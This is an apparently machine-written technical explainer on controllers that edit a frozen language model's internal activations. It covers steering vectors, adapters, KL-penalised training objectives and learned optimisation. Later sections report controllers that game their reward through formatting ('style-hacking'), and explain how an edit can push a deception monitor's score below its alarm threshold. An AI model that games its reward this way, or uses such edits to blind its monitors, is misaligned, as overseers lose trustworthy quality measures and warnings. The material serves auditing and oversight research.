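# Overseeing composite systems in which a trained controller edits another model's internal states

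## What a composite of controller and base model is

A composite system consists of a base model and a controller. The base model is a pretrained network, nearly always a language model, whose weights usually stay fixed. The controller is trained separately and changes the base model's internal states as the base model runs. It can be a single list of numbers or a network about as large as the base model. Both parts affect the text a user reads, so a base model that passes a test on its own may fail it with the controller attached.

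Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, built a typical composite. They froze the weights of Gemma-2, a family of open language models from Google, and attached a small network at one layer. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the network reads what the model has computed for that token so far, calculates a correction and adds it before the next layer runs. They trained only this network, using pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

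### Activations, the residual stream and features

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector a layer produces for a token is an activation. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, and the next layer starts from that total.

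Most controllers edit the residual stream, where an edit reaches everything a layer passes on. An edit to the MLP's output alone misses much of this. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that in a Llama model, the MLP's output is only 40–70% as large as the whole layer's output.

Write h for the activation before the edit. The controller replaces it:

h → h + g(h)

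Here g is the function the controller has learned. Every later layer computes on the edited vector, and nothing in that vector marks which part came from the controller. Ferrao and colleagues point out that their controller receives only the activation at its own layer, so it applies the same correction to two different lines of computation that arrive at the same activation.

Activations are hard to read directly, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each activation as a sum of a few parts from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation x into a longer list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Its decoder rebuilds x from that list. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total of the feature strengths, and the second penalty drives most strengths to zero. Each feature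 corresponds to a direction in activation space, and researchers can often name it, for example "code syntax" or "flattery". Adding a multiple of that direction to an activation pushes the model's output toward what the feature represents.

Ferrao and colleagues' controller assigns each feature in the dictionary a positive number to turn it up, a negative number to turn it down, or zero to leave it unchanged. Adjustments below a learned threshold also leave the feature unchanged. The decoder then converts these numbers into a correction.

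### Four questions that sort controllers

*Is the edit fixed, or does it depend on the input?* The simplest controller, a steering vector, is a fixed direction v multiplied by a strength m, so g(h) = mv for every token of every text. A common way to find v is to average the model's activations over texts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over texts that do not. Ferrao and colleagues' adapter instead computes a new correction from each activation, so it can adapt the edit to the input. This also makes auditing harder, because the adapter may make a harmless edit on the test prompts and a different one on other inputs.

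*Does it act on activations or on weights?* The difference is smaller than it sounds. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from a single linear step inside a layer, which computes Wh + b from a weight matrix W and a constant vector b. A steering vector changes b. LoRA, the commonest kind of adapter (a small set of trained parameters attached to a base model), leaves b alone and adds to W the product of two thin matrices, BA. Either way the resulting activation shifts by

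Δh = ΔW h + Δb

and the methods differ only in which term they fill in. They also differ in size. For a step with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, a steering vector has 2,000 numbers, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has 32,000, and retraining the whole step means about four million.

The match is not exact, though. Adila and colleagues derive it only for small changes. They also show that, within a layer, a weight update to the MLP cannot change the part of the signal that bypasses the MLP, whereas an edit to the residual stream changes both parts together. Training the two kinds of edit jointly performed up to 3.8% better than training either alone. They also differ in practice, because an engineer can merge a LoRA adapter into the weights, which leaves no separate controller to inspect or switch off.

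A controller can be trained on examples, preferences or a reward. Examples give it outputs to imitate, and preferences indicate which of two outputs is better. A reward gives it only a number to raise, by whatever edits it can find. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) uses a reward to train a small network that picks one sparse autoencoder feature to amplify at each token. On question-answering tasks, the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct. A method's name can be misleading about its training signal. For example, Ferrao and colleagues call their method feature steering "with reinforcement learning", but its training loss comes directly from a fixed set of preference pairs.

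Controllers differ in how easily a person can read what they do. Cho and colleagues' policy produces a log with one named feature per token, and Ferrao and colleagues' adapter produces a list of the features it turned up or down. A LoRA adapter produces only two matrices of numbers, which are harder to interpret. Reading the first two controllers still depends on the features' names, which often come from automated descriptions, and a feature can do more than its name suggests.

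### Controllers that take instructions in words

With ordinary steering vectors, someone has to make a new vector for each behaviour. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as parameters for another, to produce the vectors. The hypernetwork takes an instruction such as "answer in C++ syntax" and, in its best version, also reads the base model's activations on the user's prompt. It then produces one vector, which the system adds at every token position. Training used about 16,000 instructions, compared the steered base model's output with a labelled answer, and adjusted only the hypernetwork. This controller is sizeable because it starts as a copy of the base model with its later layers removed.

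FLAS, from Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replaces the single push with a path. A trained block looks at the current activation and at a description c of the wanted behaviour, and gives a velocity v, the direction in which the activation should move next. The system takes a small step, asks again, and repeats, three times by default:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

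N is the number of steps and T sets the overall strength. The learned paths curve and differ from token to token. If v were the same everywhere for a given description, the formula would reduce to an ordinary steering vector of strength T.

Both groups measured success on AxBench, a benchmark for concept steering. A language model judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it shows the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. The table shows results for concepts that neither controller was trained on.

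| Method | Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | Gemma-2, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the request in the prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

FLAS beats plain prompting by a wide margin on the smaller model but only narrowly on the larger one, and this comparison relies on three scores from a single judge. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the same two models and added eleven measures of side effects, including mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation-editing method produced more of the wanted behaviour than prompting without also doing more damage overall. On the smaller model, FLAS's gain in the wanted behaviour fell from 1.06 with English prompts to an average of 0.47 with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. HyperSteer's gain stayed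 at about 0.80, but the loss in its answers' relevance to the question rose from 0.34 to 0.72.

A controller can also be a general-purpose language model. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes weight-space programming, in which such a model reads another network's weights and writes new ones to fit a plain-language request, without gradient descent. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), MIT researchers produced the first results working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which repaired a fault in a small language model, among other things.

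Some weight edits begin as activation edits. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave four weight editors worked examples of a task. In most runs, the editor measured how the examples shifted the weaker model's residual stream, then wrote that shift into that model's weights. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) similarly reports that the core of a weight edit found by ordinary training was a constant vector, in effect a steering vector stored in the weights. Weight edits are a borderline case under the definition of a composite, because the editor is no longer present when the edited model runs.

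| Controller | Edit depends on input? | Acts on | Trained on | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | No | Activations | Usually contrasting examples | One direction, named for its purpose |
| LoRA adapter | Yes | Weights | Examples, preferences or reward | No |
| Feature adapter (Ferrao and colleagues) | Yes | Activations | Preferences | Yes, through feature names |
| Per-token policy (Cho and colleagues) | Yes | Activations | Reward | Yes, as a log |
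| HyperSteer | Yes, one vector per prompt | Activations | Examples | The instruction is, the vector is not |
| FLAS | Yes, at each token | Activations | Examples | The description is, the path is not |
| Language model as editor | The weight change is fixed, its effect varies | Weights | No training for the particular edit | Only through the editor's own account |

### Proxy reward and reward hacking

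Nobody can express everything they want from a language model as a number, so the controller instead learns to raise a measured score, called the proxy reward. This could be the correctness of a final answer, a judge's mark or a preference model's rating. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective as r* and the proxy as r̃, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model toward outputs that score well on r̃ but worse on r*. According to their survey, the most common form exploits surface features such as length, formatting and a deferential tone, which are correlated with good answers in the training data but are easier to produce.

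This leaves open what counts as a reasonable proxy, and how bad the outcome has to be. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define both relative to a base policy, the behaviour the system starts from. A score is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that score leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars are used to smooth the flow of traffic. Average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. When a learning algorithm optimises for speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes become longer.

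The definition suits composites unusually well because the base policy is readily available as the base model with the controller switched off. It also shows where the danger lies, since the correlation holds for the base model's behavior without the controller, and the controller's whole function is to change that behavior.

In everyday use the term is looser and covers any gain in proxy reward by a route that does not serve the purpose behind it, even if the result is no worse than the base model's. A controller that raises its reward by adding bullet points to otherwise unchanged answers is hacking in the loose sense but perhaps not in the strict one. A held-out evaluator, meaning a judge or test not used in training, can help distinguish the two. Many training set-ups also include a KL penalty, which grows as the system's output probabilities move away from the base model's, to keep the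 optimiser near the region where the proxy is still a meaningful measure.

### Why people build composites, and what goes unchecked

The most obvious advantage of a controller is that it has few parameters to train. Adila and colleagues came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full retraining, on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. Most activation edits also have an adjustable strength. Because the base model's weights don't change, switching the controller off restores the original model exactly, and one copy of the base model can serve many controllers.

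Editing a model's internal states can damage its behaviour even though its weights stay the same. One of the stronger methods that Yang and colleagues tested raised the wanted behaviour by 1.30 points on a two-point scale but worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their range. Stronger interventions generally did more damage.

The oversight problem arises because the two parts are tested separately. The base model's developer tests the base model, and whoever trains the controller measures the behaviour it is meant to produce, often with the same kind of judge that guided the training. Both parts may have passed these checks without anyone having checked the pair. Testing the controller more thoroughly on its own can't fix this, because it produces no text without a base model. There are also many pairs to check, since every strength setting makes a slightly different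 system, and a controller that takes instructions in words makes a new one for each instruction. Sun and colleagues warn that people could use steering to get around a model's safety training, and they call for audits.

Researchers can test how well an audit works by running it on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, without telling the investigator what the flaw is. If this blind audit misses the flaw, a clean result on a real composite is weak evidence that the composite has no flaws.

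## Theory: where the composite's goals come from

### The base model as the controller's environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, while an environment determines what each action leads to. In a composite, the controller is the agent and the frozen base model is its environment. Cho and colleagues define the state for their feature-picking controller as the activation at one layer, and the action as the feature to amplify. The rest of the base model's computation turns the edited activation into the next token, which leads to the next state. The reward is the score of the finished answer.

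Training can reinforce an edit only if the edit already makes the base model give a higher-scoring answer. The possible behaviours therefore come from the base model, and the proxy reward determines which of them training reinforces.

The controller also works from partial information, because it reads only one layer. Training fits it closely to the base model's responses. Cho and colleagues trained their controller with a fixed edit strength, then tried three rules that varied the strength from token to token. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from about 56% to between 40% and 42%.

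### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, write y for a complete answer, p_base(y) for the probability that the base model gives it, and π(y) for the probability that the composite gives it. R(y) is the proxy reward. With a KL penalty, training maximises

J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ p_base)

The first term is the composite's average reward. The second is the average of log(π(y)/p_base(y)) over the composite's answers, multiplied by β, a positive number that sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the base model.

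Suppose for now that the controller could produce any distribution over answers. Define

p*(y) = p_base(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log p*(y) − β log p_base(y) + β log Z. If we put this into J, the p_base terms cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ p*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So p* is the unique optimum, and any other distribution scores lower on the objective by exactly β times its divergence from p*. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the result in this form. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives p* by setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each answer.

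The ratio of two answers' probabilities shows how the base model and the reward mix:

p*(y₁)/p*(y₂) = [p_base(y₁)/p_base(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

Suppose the base model gives a plain answer 99% of the time and a heavily formatted one 1% of the time, and the formatted answer earns one more point of reward. The optimal composite gives the formatted answer 2.7% of the time with β = 1, 60% with β = 0.2, and 99.6% with β = 0.1. If two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base model. Any fault of the base model that doesn't affect the reward therefore carries over into the composite.

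Fan's derivation assumes that the composite gives no probability to answers the base model could never produce. This rules out very little, since a language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. An answer with a probability of one in 10²⁰ under the base model can still become as likely in the composite as a near-certain one if its reward is higher by about 46β. The base model's repertoire is therefore better described by how much extra reward each answer needs to become likely than by a fixed list of possible answers.

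Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or shares it among several if they tie. This happens even if the reward measures quality perfectly, so a loss of variety is not by itself a sign of reward hacking.

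Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a way to describe such a mixture as one agent made of several. They treat each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and take the log-probability it gives an outcome as its utility for that outcome. To combine agents, they raise each distribution to a weight, multiply the results and rescale, with the weights adding up to 1. The optimum p* has this form, as an equal mixture of the base model and a version of it that the reward has tilted twice as strongly as p*.

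An agent gains from joining if its average utility is higher under the combined distribution than under its own. Lee and colleagues prove that with only two possible outcomes, two agents that differ can't combine in a way that benefits one without harming the other. With three or more outcomes, some combinations benefit every agent. By this measure, a controller that shifts the answers to a yes-or-no question always leaves either itself or the model it edits worse off. But the theorems concern distributions and don't establish that a network contains parts with interests. Log-probability is a natural utility for a model trained to predict text, but less so for a controller trained on a reward.

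### What a restricted edit site changes

A real controller can't produce every distribution. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies edits to the last activation before the output step, which turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Adding a vector u there multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on u, and the model then rescales the probabilities. p* also multiplies the base model's probabilities by factors, but u can't produce every combination of factors because it has at most a few thousand adjustable numbers, while a vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens. In the paper's method, u also depends only on the prompt and the position in the answer, so it doesn't change with the words already generated.

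The optimum asks for more. Token by token, it is

p*(next token) ∝ p_base(next token) × average of exp(R/β) over the base model's continuations from that token

To match this, a controller would have to forecast the scores of the answers that could follow each token, which it generally can't do. J falls by β times the composite's divergence from p*, KL(π ‖ p*), so the best reachable composite is the one with the smallest divergence, as Entesari and colleagues also derive. This divergence is large when the composite gives answers that p* nearly rules out, but it can stay modest when the composite leaves out some good ones. A composite with a restricted controller may therefore give only one kind of high-scoring answer.

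Edits at earlier layers are harder to analyse because nonlinear steps lie between the edit and the output, so the edit no longer acts as a simple factor on each token's probability. These edits also change what the later layers compute, so they can have effects that no single edit at the last layer would have.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one. A composite can give a bad answer because that answer earns a high reward, or because changes at the edit site can't produce better answers that would earn a higher one. A more flexible controller helps with the second problem but makes the first worse by bringing the composite closer to a bad target.

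The KL penalty also treats edits of equal length differently. For small edits to the last activation, Entesari and colleagues show that the cost at one token is about

KL ≈ ½ uᵀFu

where F is a matrix, called the Fisher information, that measures how sensitive the token probabilities are to each direction of edit. An edit that raises every token's score by the same amount costs nothing, because the probabilities don't change. The approximation can fail for large edits.

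### Edits as weight changes

Suppose the next linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. After an edit it computes

W(h + g(h)) = Wh + W g(h)

For a steering vector, the extra term is the constant change in bias already described. Ferrao and colleagues work out the harder case of their adapter, whose edit depends on the input. Let A be the matrix that scores the features and D the decoder. As long as the same k features stay above the adapter's threshold, the edit is a linear function of h plus a constant:

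g(h) = D M A h + c

M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active feature and a 0 for every other. Substituting this into the first equation gives

W(h + g(h)) = (W + W D M A) h + W c

The edit is now a weight change, W D M A, plus a change in the bias. The weight change has rank at most k, meaning it can produce at most k independent directions. On average the adapter steered 95 features in the smaller Gemma-2 model and 58 in the larger one. The models' activations have thousands of dimensions, so the change is of low rank. It also depends on the input, because a different h can activate different features.

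An equivalence of this kind is easy to get for one input at a time. For any edit and any non-zero h,

g(h) = [g(h) hᵀ / (hᵀh)] h

so every edit equals a weight change of rank one for that particular h. For example, if h = (1, 2) and the edit adds (0, 1), a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.4) has the same effect. But for the input (2, −1) this matrix adds nothing, while a steering vector would still add (0, 1). The useful question is how many inputs one fixed matrix can serve.

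Ferrao and colleagues' proof also leaves out the residual connection. In a real transformer, that connection carries the edited activation past the next layer to all the later ones, so reproducing the edit in the weights would take coordinated changes to many matrices. Ferrao and colleagues also argue that, because their edits are a special case of LoRA updates, a proof about LoRA applies to them. That proof shows that LoRA can turn a model into any other of the same architecture if the rank is high enough. Their argument is weak, because a special case can do less than the general method. They note that the proof may require changes at every layer, whereas their adapter edits only one.

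The method in *Steer2Edit* (2026), which the paper describes as training-free, converts a steering vector into weight changes of the form λukᵀ in selected components of the model. Each change adds the direction u to the component's output in proportion to how strongly the input matches the direction k. The original vector acts on every input, while the weight changes act mainly on inputs that resemble k, so the two can behave differently and need separate tests.

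### Is a composite just another fine-tuned model?

The formula for p* contains the base model and the reward but not the controller, so reinforcement learning on the base model's own weights, with the same reward and β, would have the same optimum. Adila and colleagues also argue that a flexible enough controller could imitate any fine-tuning. If the edit at some layer is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, the edited activation matches the fine-tuned one exactly. In their experiments, simple linear edits were enough to recover most of the effect of fine-tuning.

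The match can fail when the edits are limited in form. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a layer that computes x + F(x), where x is the part that bypasses the MLP and F(x) is the MLP's contribution. Let x be a single number and F(x) = ReLU(x), which is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Retraining the MLP's output weights can change how much of F(x) is added but cannot change x. A linear edit after the layer can only scale the whole sum. Neither change alone can produce the absolute value of x, which equals −x + 2F(x), but the two together can. A limited controller and a fine-tuned model can therefore learn different functions even with the same reward.

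A controller brings its own objective, which is the other view's reason for treating it separately, but fine-tuning on the same reward would bring the same objective. A separate controller does give auditors a place to inspect. If it edits only one layer, it affects the output only through g(h), so recording g(h) at each token captures the whole intervention. An auditor can also set the edit to zero and rerun the same prompt. A fine-tuned model's activations can be compared with the original's, but the changes may be spread across every layer.

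But a complete record of the edits does not explain the composite's behavior. Ferrao and colleagues express their edits in a fixed dictionary of features, which makes runs easier to compare, but they acknowledge that this prevents them from discovering new concepts that emerge during training. It is reasonable to treat a composite as a fine-tuned model and test the whole to predict what it will do, but the separate controller is worth keeping for finding out why it does it.

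### When a controller counts as an optimizer

So far "goal" has meant the reward used in training, which is not always what the trained system pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This definition depends on how the system works, so behaviour alone can't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a way to do that.

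"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes three objectives. The base objective is what training uses to select the system ("base" refers to the training process, not to a base model). The mesa-objective is what a learned optimizer uses in its own search. The behavioural objective is what an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Every controller trained on a reward has a base objective, but only a controller that searches has a mesa-objective. Any controller can be given a behavioural objective, though for a simple controller that objective may be as uninformative as "act like this controller".

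A steering vector has no goals, even if it was trained on a reward, because all the optimising happens in training and the controller then adds the same numbers every time it runs. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained such vectors for small game-playing networks, including one that could reach its goal by either of two routes. They measured how small changes to the network's activations would alter the probability of each action, weighted the results by the reward that followed, and averaged them into one vector. This vector raised the probability of taking the requested route from 0.43 to 0.82. The usual method of subtracting average activations left it at 0.41, because the activations at the fork are identical whichever route the network goes on to take.

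A controller may base its edits on the input without searching through options as an optimizer does. Cho and colleagues' policy scores about 16,000 features and picks the highest, much as an image classifier picks the highest-scoring label, and Hubinger and colleagues say that such classifiers are not, in general, optimizers. FLAS, the path-following controller of Jin and colleagues, takes several steps, but nothing in its design compares alternative paths.

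Controllers that use a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can come closer to search. They move the activation in the direction that most increases the probe's score. *WAQS* (2026) explains that for a linear probe this direction is always the same, so the edit is fixed. For a nonlinear probe the direction depends on the current activation, so the controller has to recompute it at every token. Each recomputed edit is a single step toward a higher explicit score, which is a very limited kind of search.

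Entesari and colleagues' method is an optimizer. For each prompt, it generates several answers, scores them with the reward, adjusts its steering vectors and repeats the process. The engineers wrote both the search and its objective, so there is no hidden mesa-objective. A bad reward is still a danger, and Entesari and colleagues warn that strong steering against an imperfect evaluator can favour answers that exploit it.

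A controller might learn to search without anyone designing it to. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this in a small recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Training rewarded good play and included no planning algorithm, but the network stores future moves in particular parts of its internal state. It builds paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and drops the last steps of paths that run into obstacles. When the researchers cleared, for a single step, the 59 channels that hold these plans, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they cleared 37 other channels.

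This makes learned search in a controller plausible, but the setting was favourable. The network could refine a plan over many steps, and its internal state was laid out like the game board. Many controllers are only one or two layers deep and keep no memory between tokens. Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search to be more likely when a network has more capacity, can store intermediate results and faces more varied tasks. They illustrate the effect of variety with a simple model in which training chooses x, the amount of search the learned system does for itself, to maximise

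(P − f(x))/N + x

P is the total optimising effort available in training, f(x) is the effort needed to produce a system that can do an amount x of search, and N is the number of situations that each need a different solution. As N grows, less effort is available to tune for each situation, while the ability to search helps in all of them. N is small for a controller that handles one writing style and much larger for one that must carry out any instruction, such as HyperSteer or FLAS.

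The two kinds of controller fail differently on new inputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, since both work equally well in training. If it searches for red things, it will find them efficiently even when they are not doors. A fixed edit can also do harm on new inputs, but it can't work out a new way of reaching the wrong goal. The base model still might, since a steering vector can strengthen goal-directed behaviour that the base model already has, so showing that the controller doesn't search doesn't rule out search in the composite.

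### A worked example

Take an invented controller whose edit has two parts. The style part, a, makes answers look better, and the truth part, b, makes them more accurate. The size of the edit is c, where c² = a² + b². The proxy reward values both but overvalues style:

proxy reward = 3a + b

real quality = b − 0.5a²

Adding a little style does almost no harm, but adding a lot lowers real quality. The unedited base model scores zero on both measures. Among edits of size c, the one that earns the most reward points in the direction (3, 1), so a = 0.949c and b = 0.316c. Real quality is then 0.316c − 0.45c².

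| Edit | a | b | Proxy reward | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward at c = 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Highest reward at c = 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 2.21 | 0.00 |
| Highest reward at c = 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 3.16 | −0.13 |
| Style part forbidden, c = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reward keeps rising with the size of the edit, while quality peaks near c = 0.35, returns to zero near c = 0.70 and then turns negative. Between 0.35 and 0.70, further training makes the composite worse, but it is still better than the base model. By Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition, reward hacking begins at about 0.70, where the composite becomes worse than the base model. The proxy looks reasonable before training, since reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.3 if small variations in the base model's style and truthfulness are independent and equally large.

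A KL penalty helps only a little. If it is equally strong in both directions, ½β(a² + b²), the best edit has a = 3/β and b = 1/β. Raising β shortens the edit but leaves its direction unchanged. The best choice, β = 9, gives c = 0.35 and a quality of only 0.06. If the penalty on style edits is a quarter as strong, because they change the output probabilities less, the edit contains twelve times as much style as truth.

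Forbidding the style part gives a much higher quality of 1 at the same edit size, c = 1. But the proxy reward falls from 3.16 to 1, so an engineer who watched only the reward would think the change had made things worse. This remedy is harder than it looks here, because in the example someone has already identified the style part and can remove it without affecting anything else. Ferrao and colleagues' adapter also came to rely heavily on style, so the problem isn't confined to invented examples.

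### Monitoring before and after the edit

Many monitors read a model's activations for signs of trouble, such as deception. If a monitor reads them after the edit, the controller has already changed its evidence. Suppose the monitor multiplies the activation by a weight vector w and raises an alarm if the result is above 2. After the edit it computes

w·(h + g(h)) = w·h + w·g(h)

If the original activation scores 4 and the edit contributes −3, the monitor's total is 1 and it raises no alarm. A harmless, unedited activation can get the same score. An edit that raises the reward may lower the monitor's score by accident, so this can happen without the controller planning to deceive. If the reward also penalises alarms, training will favour such edits directly.

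Keeping the activation from before the edit lets the monitor distinguish the two cases by scoring h and g(h) separately. In a standard transformer, a layer's activations depend only on the text so far and on the layers below. If the controller edits only one layer, the activation just before the edit is therefore the one the base model would have produced for the same text. While the model is reading the user's prompt, this activation is fully independent of the controller. Once the composite starts to write, the controller influences the activation through the words already chosen. If the controller edits several layers, only the activations before the lowest edit match what the base model would have produced for the same text.

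An overseer should keep both h, the activation before the edit, and the activation after it. The later layers compute the answer from the edited activation, so a monitor that reads only h could miss a harmful behaviour that the edit introduces.

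## Experiments in which the controller gamed its reward

The invented controller in the worked example raised its reward by making answers look better. Researchers have found real controllers that did much the same, and others whose scores rose for more mundane reasons than their training suggested. When the base model is frozen, researchers can investigate such cases fairly easily by removing part of the controller, replacing its choices with random ones, or looking for a simpler change that has the same effect.

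### An adapter trained on preferences

Ferrao and colleagues trained two versions of their feature adapter, one for Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters and one for Gemma-2 with 9 billion. Both edit the residual stream at layer 12. From the activation, the adapter computes a number zᵢ for each feature in the dictionary, which has about 65,000 features for the smaller model and 16,000 for the larger. A soft threshold then shrinks every number toward zero:

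vᵢ = sign(zᵢ) · max(|zᵢ| − τᵢ, 0)

Here τᵢ is the learned threshold. The system adds v to the base model's existing feature strengths, sets any negative total to zero and decodes the result. Training also penalises the total size of the adjustments, which keeps their number down.

The preference pairs came from a data set called UltraFeedback. A reward model had decided which answer in each pair was better, so the labels already reflected that model's tastes. Write ℓ₊ for the average log-probability per token that the composite gives to the preferred answer, and ℓ₋ for the same average on the rejected one. With the settings in this study, the loss for one pair is

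loss = log(1 + exp(5 − 10(ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)))

This loss, called SimPO, falls as the gap between the two averages grows. It is 5.01 when a model rates both answers equally.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two averages, which leaves a loophole. Suppose the composite starts with averages of −1.0 for the preferred answer and −1.1 for the rejected one. The loss is then 4.02. If an edit lowers the averages to −3.0 and −4.0, the loss drops to 0.01, even though the composite is now much less likely to write either answer. The loss doesn't depend on what it writes instead, because training only scores answers already in the data.

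The adapters lowered the loss from 6.99 to 2.58 in the smaller model and from 6.09 to 2.46 in the larger. Ferrao and colleagues also tried two kinds of fixed steering vector on the smaller model at several strengths, but the lowest loss they reached was 5.39. The adapters' low loss therefore depended on edits that vary with the input.

### Style features and alignment features

To find out how the adapters had lowered the loss, Ferrao and colleagues sorted the features into groups. A language model had already written a short description of each feature. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, used these descriptions to pick out features about style (such as punctuation, lists, headings and text length) and features about "alignment", a broad group that included honesty, ethics, refusal, flattery and planning.

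On the preference data, style features made up 19% of the active features in the smaller base model. The adapter raised that share by 155%, to about half. In the larger model it rose by 256%, from 12% to about 42%. The share of alignment features fell by 44% in the smaller model and 54% in the larger.

An active feature may have little effect on the loss, so a count of active features cannot establish that the adapters traded honesty for formatting, even though these figures make it look that way. Ferrao and colleagues therefore set the adapter's adjustments to zero for one group of features at a time and measured the loss again.

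| Adjustments switched off | Loss, 2 billion parameters | Loss, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both groups | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Without its style adjustments, the smaller composite had about the same loss as a model that rates the two answers equally. The adapter also turned down alignment features, but this hardly lowered the loss. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", a form of reward hacking in which the controller lowers its loss through presentation instead of content.

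The name fits the smaller model better than the larger one. In the larger model, the adapter lowered the loss by 3.63, and switching off the style adjustments raised it by only 0.75. Switching off both groups together raised it by 1.64, well above the 0.96 total from switching off each group separately, so the groups interact. More than half of the improvement remained with both groups off, and it came from features in neither group.

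Some of those features may have been style features that the classifier missed. One of the researchers labelled 300 descriptions by hand for each category and model, without seeing the classifier's answers. The classifier found only 23 of the 67 descriptions that the researcher considered stylistic in the larger model's sample, and 69 of 94 in the smaller model's. It erred the other way on alignment, where the researcher judged nearly half of the descriptions it picked out to be unrelated.

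To check whether such errors could explain their result, Ferrao and colleagues assumed that every wrongly included feature had no effect. Style adjustments still mattered about 22 times as much per feature as alignment adjustments in the smaller model, and about three times as much in the larger. These averages include every feature in a group, even the many that the adapter rarely adjusts, so the totals in the table are more reliable. The totals support the claim about style strongly for one model and moderately for the other.

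### Low loss, unreadable answers

The evidence so far does not show that the composites wrote worse answers. To test this, Ferrao and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each answer with one from a reference model. The judge was not used in training. The score is the share of comparisons won, corrected for length. They also ran GSM8K (school mathematics problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects). All the scores below except the loss are percentages.

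| System | Loss | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 billion parameters** | | | | | |
| Unedited | 6.99 | 8.5 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 30.1 |
| Adapter | 2.58 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 56.1 | 42.0 |
| Adapter, style barred | 3.90 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 60.1 | 42.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.19 | not reported | 4.4 | 61.4 | 50.3 |
| **9 billion parameters** | | | | | |
| Unedited | 6.09 | 34.7 | 75.7 | 61.0 | 33.9 |
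| Adapter | 2.46 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 62.1 | 43.7 |
| Adapter, style barred | 2.62 | 5.6 | 18.6 | 62.8 | 40.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.74 | not reported | 77.8 | 59.4 | 58.2 |

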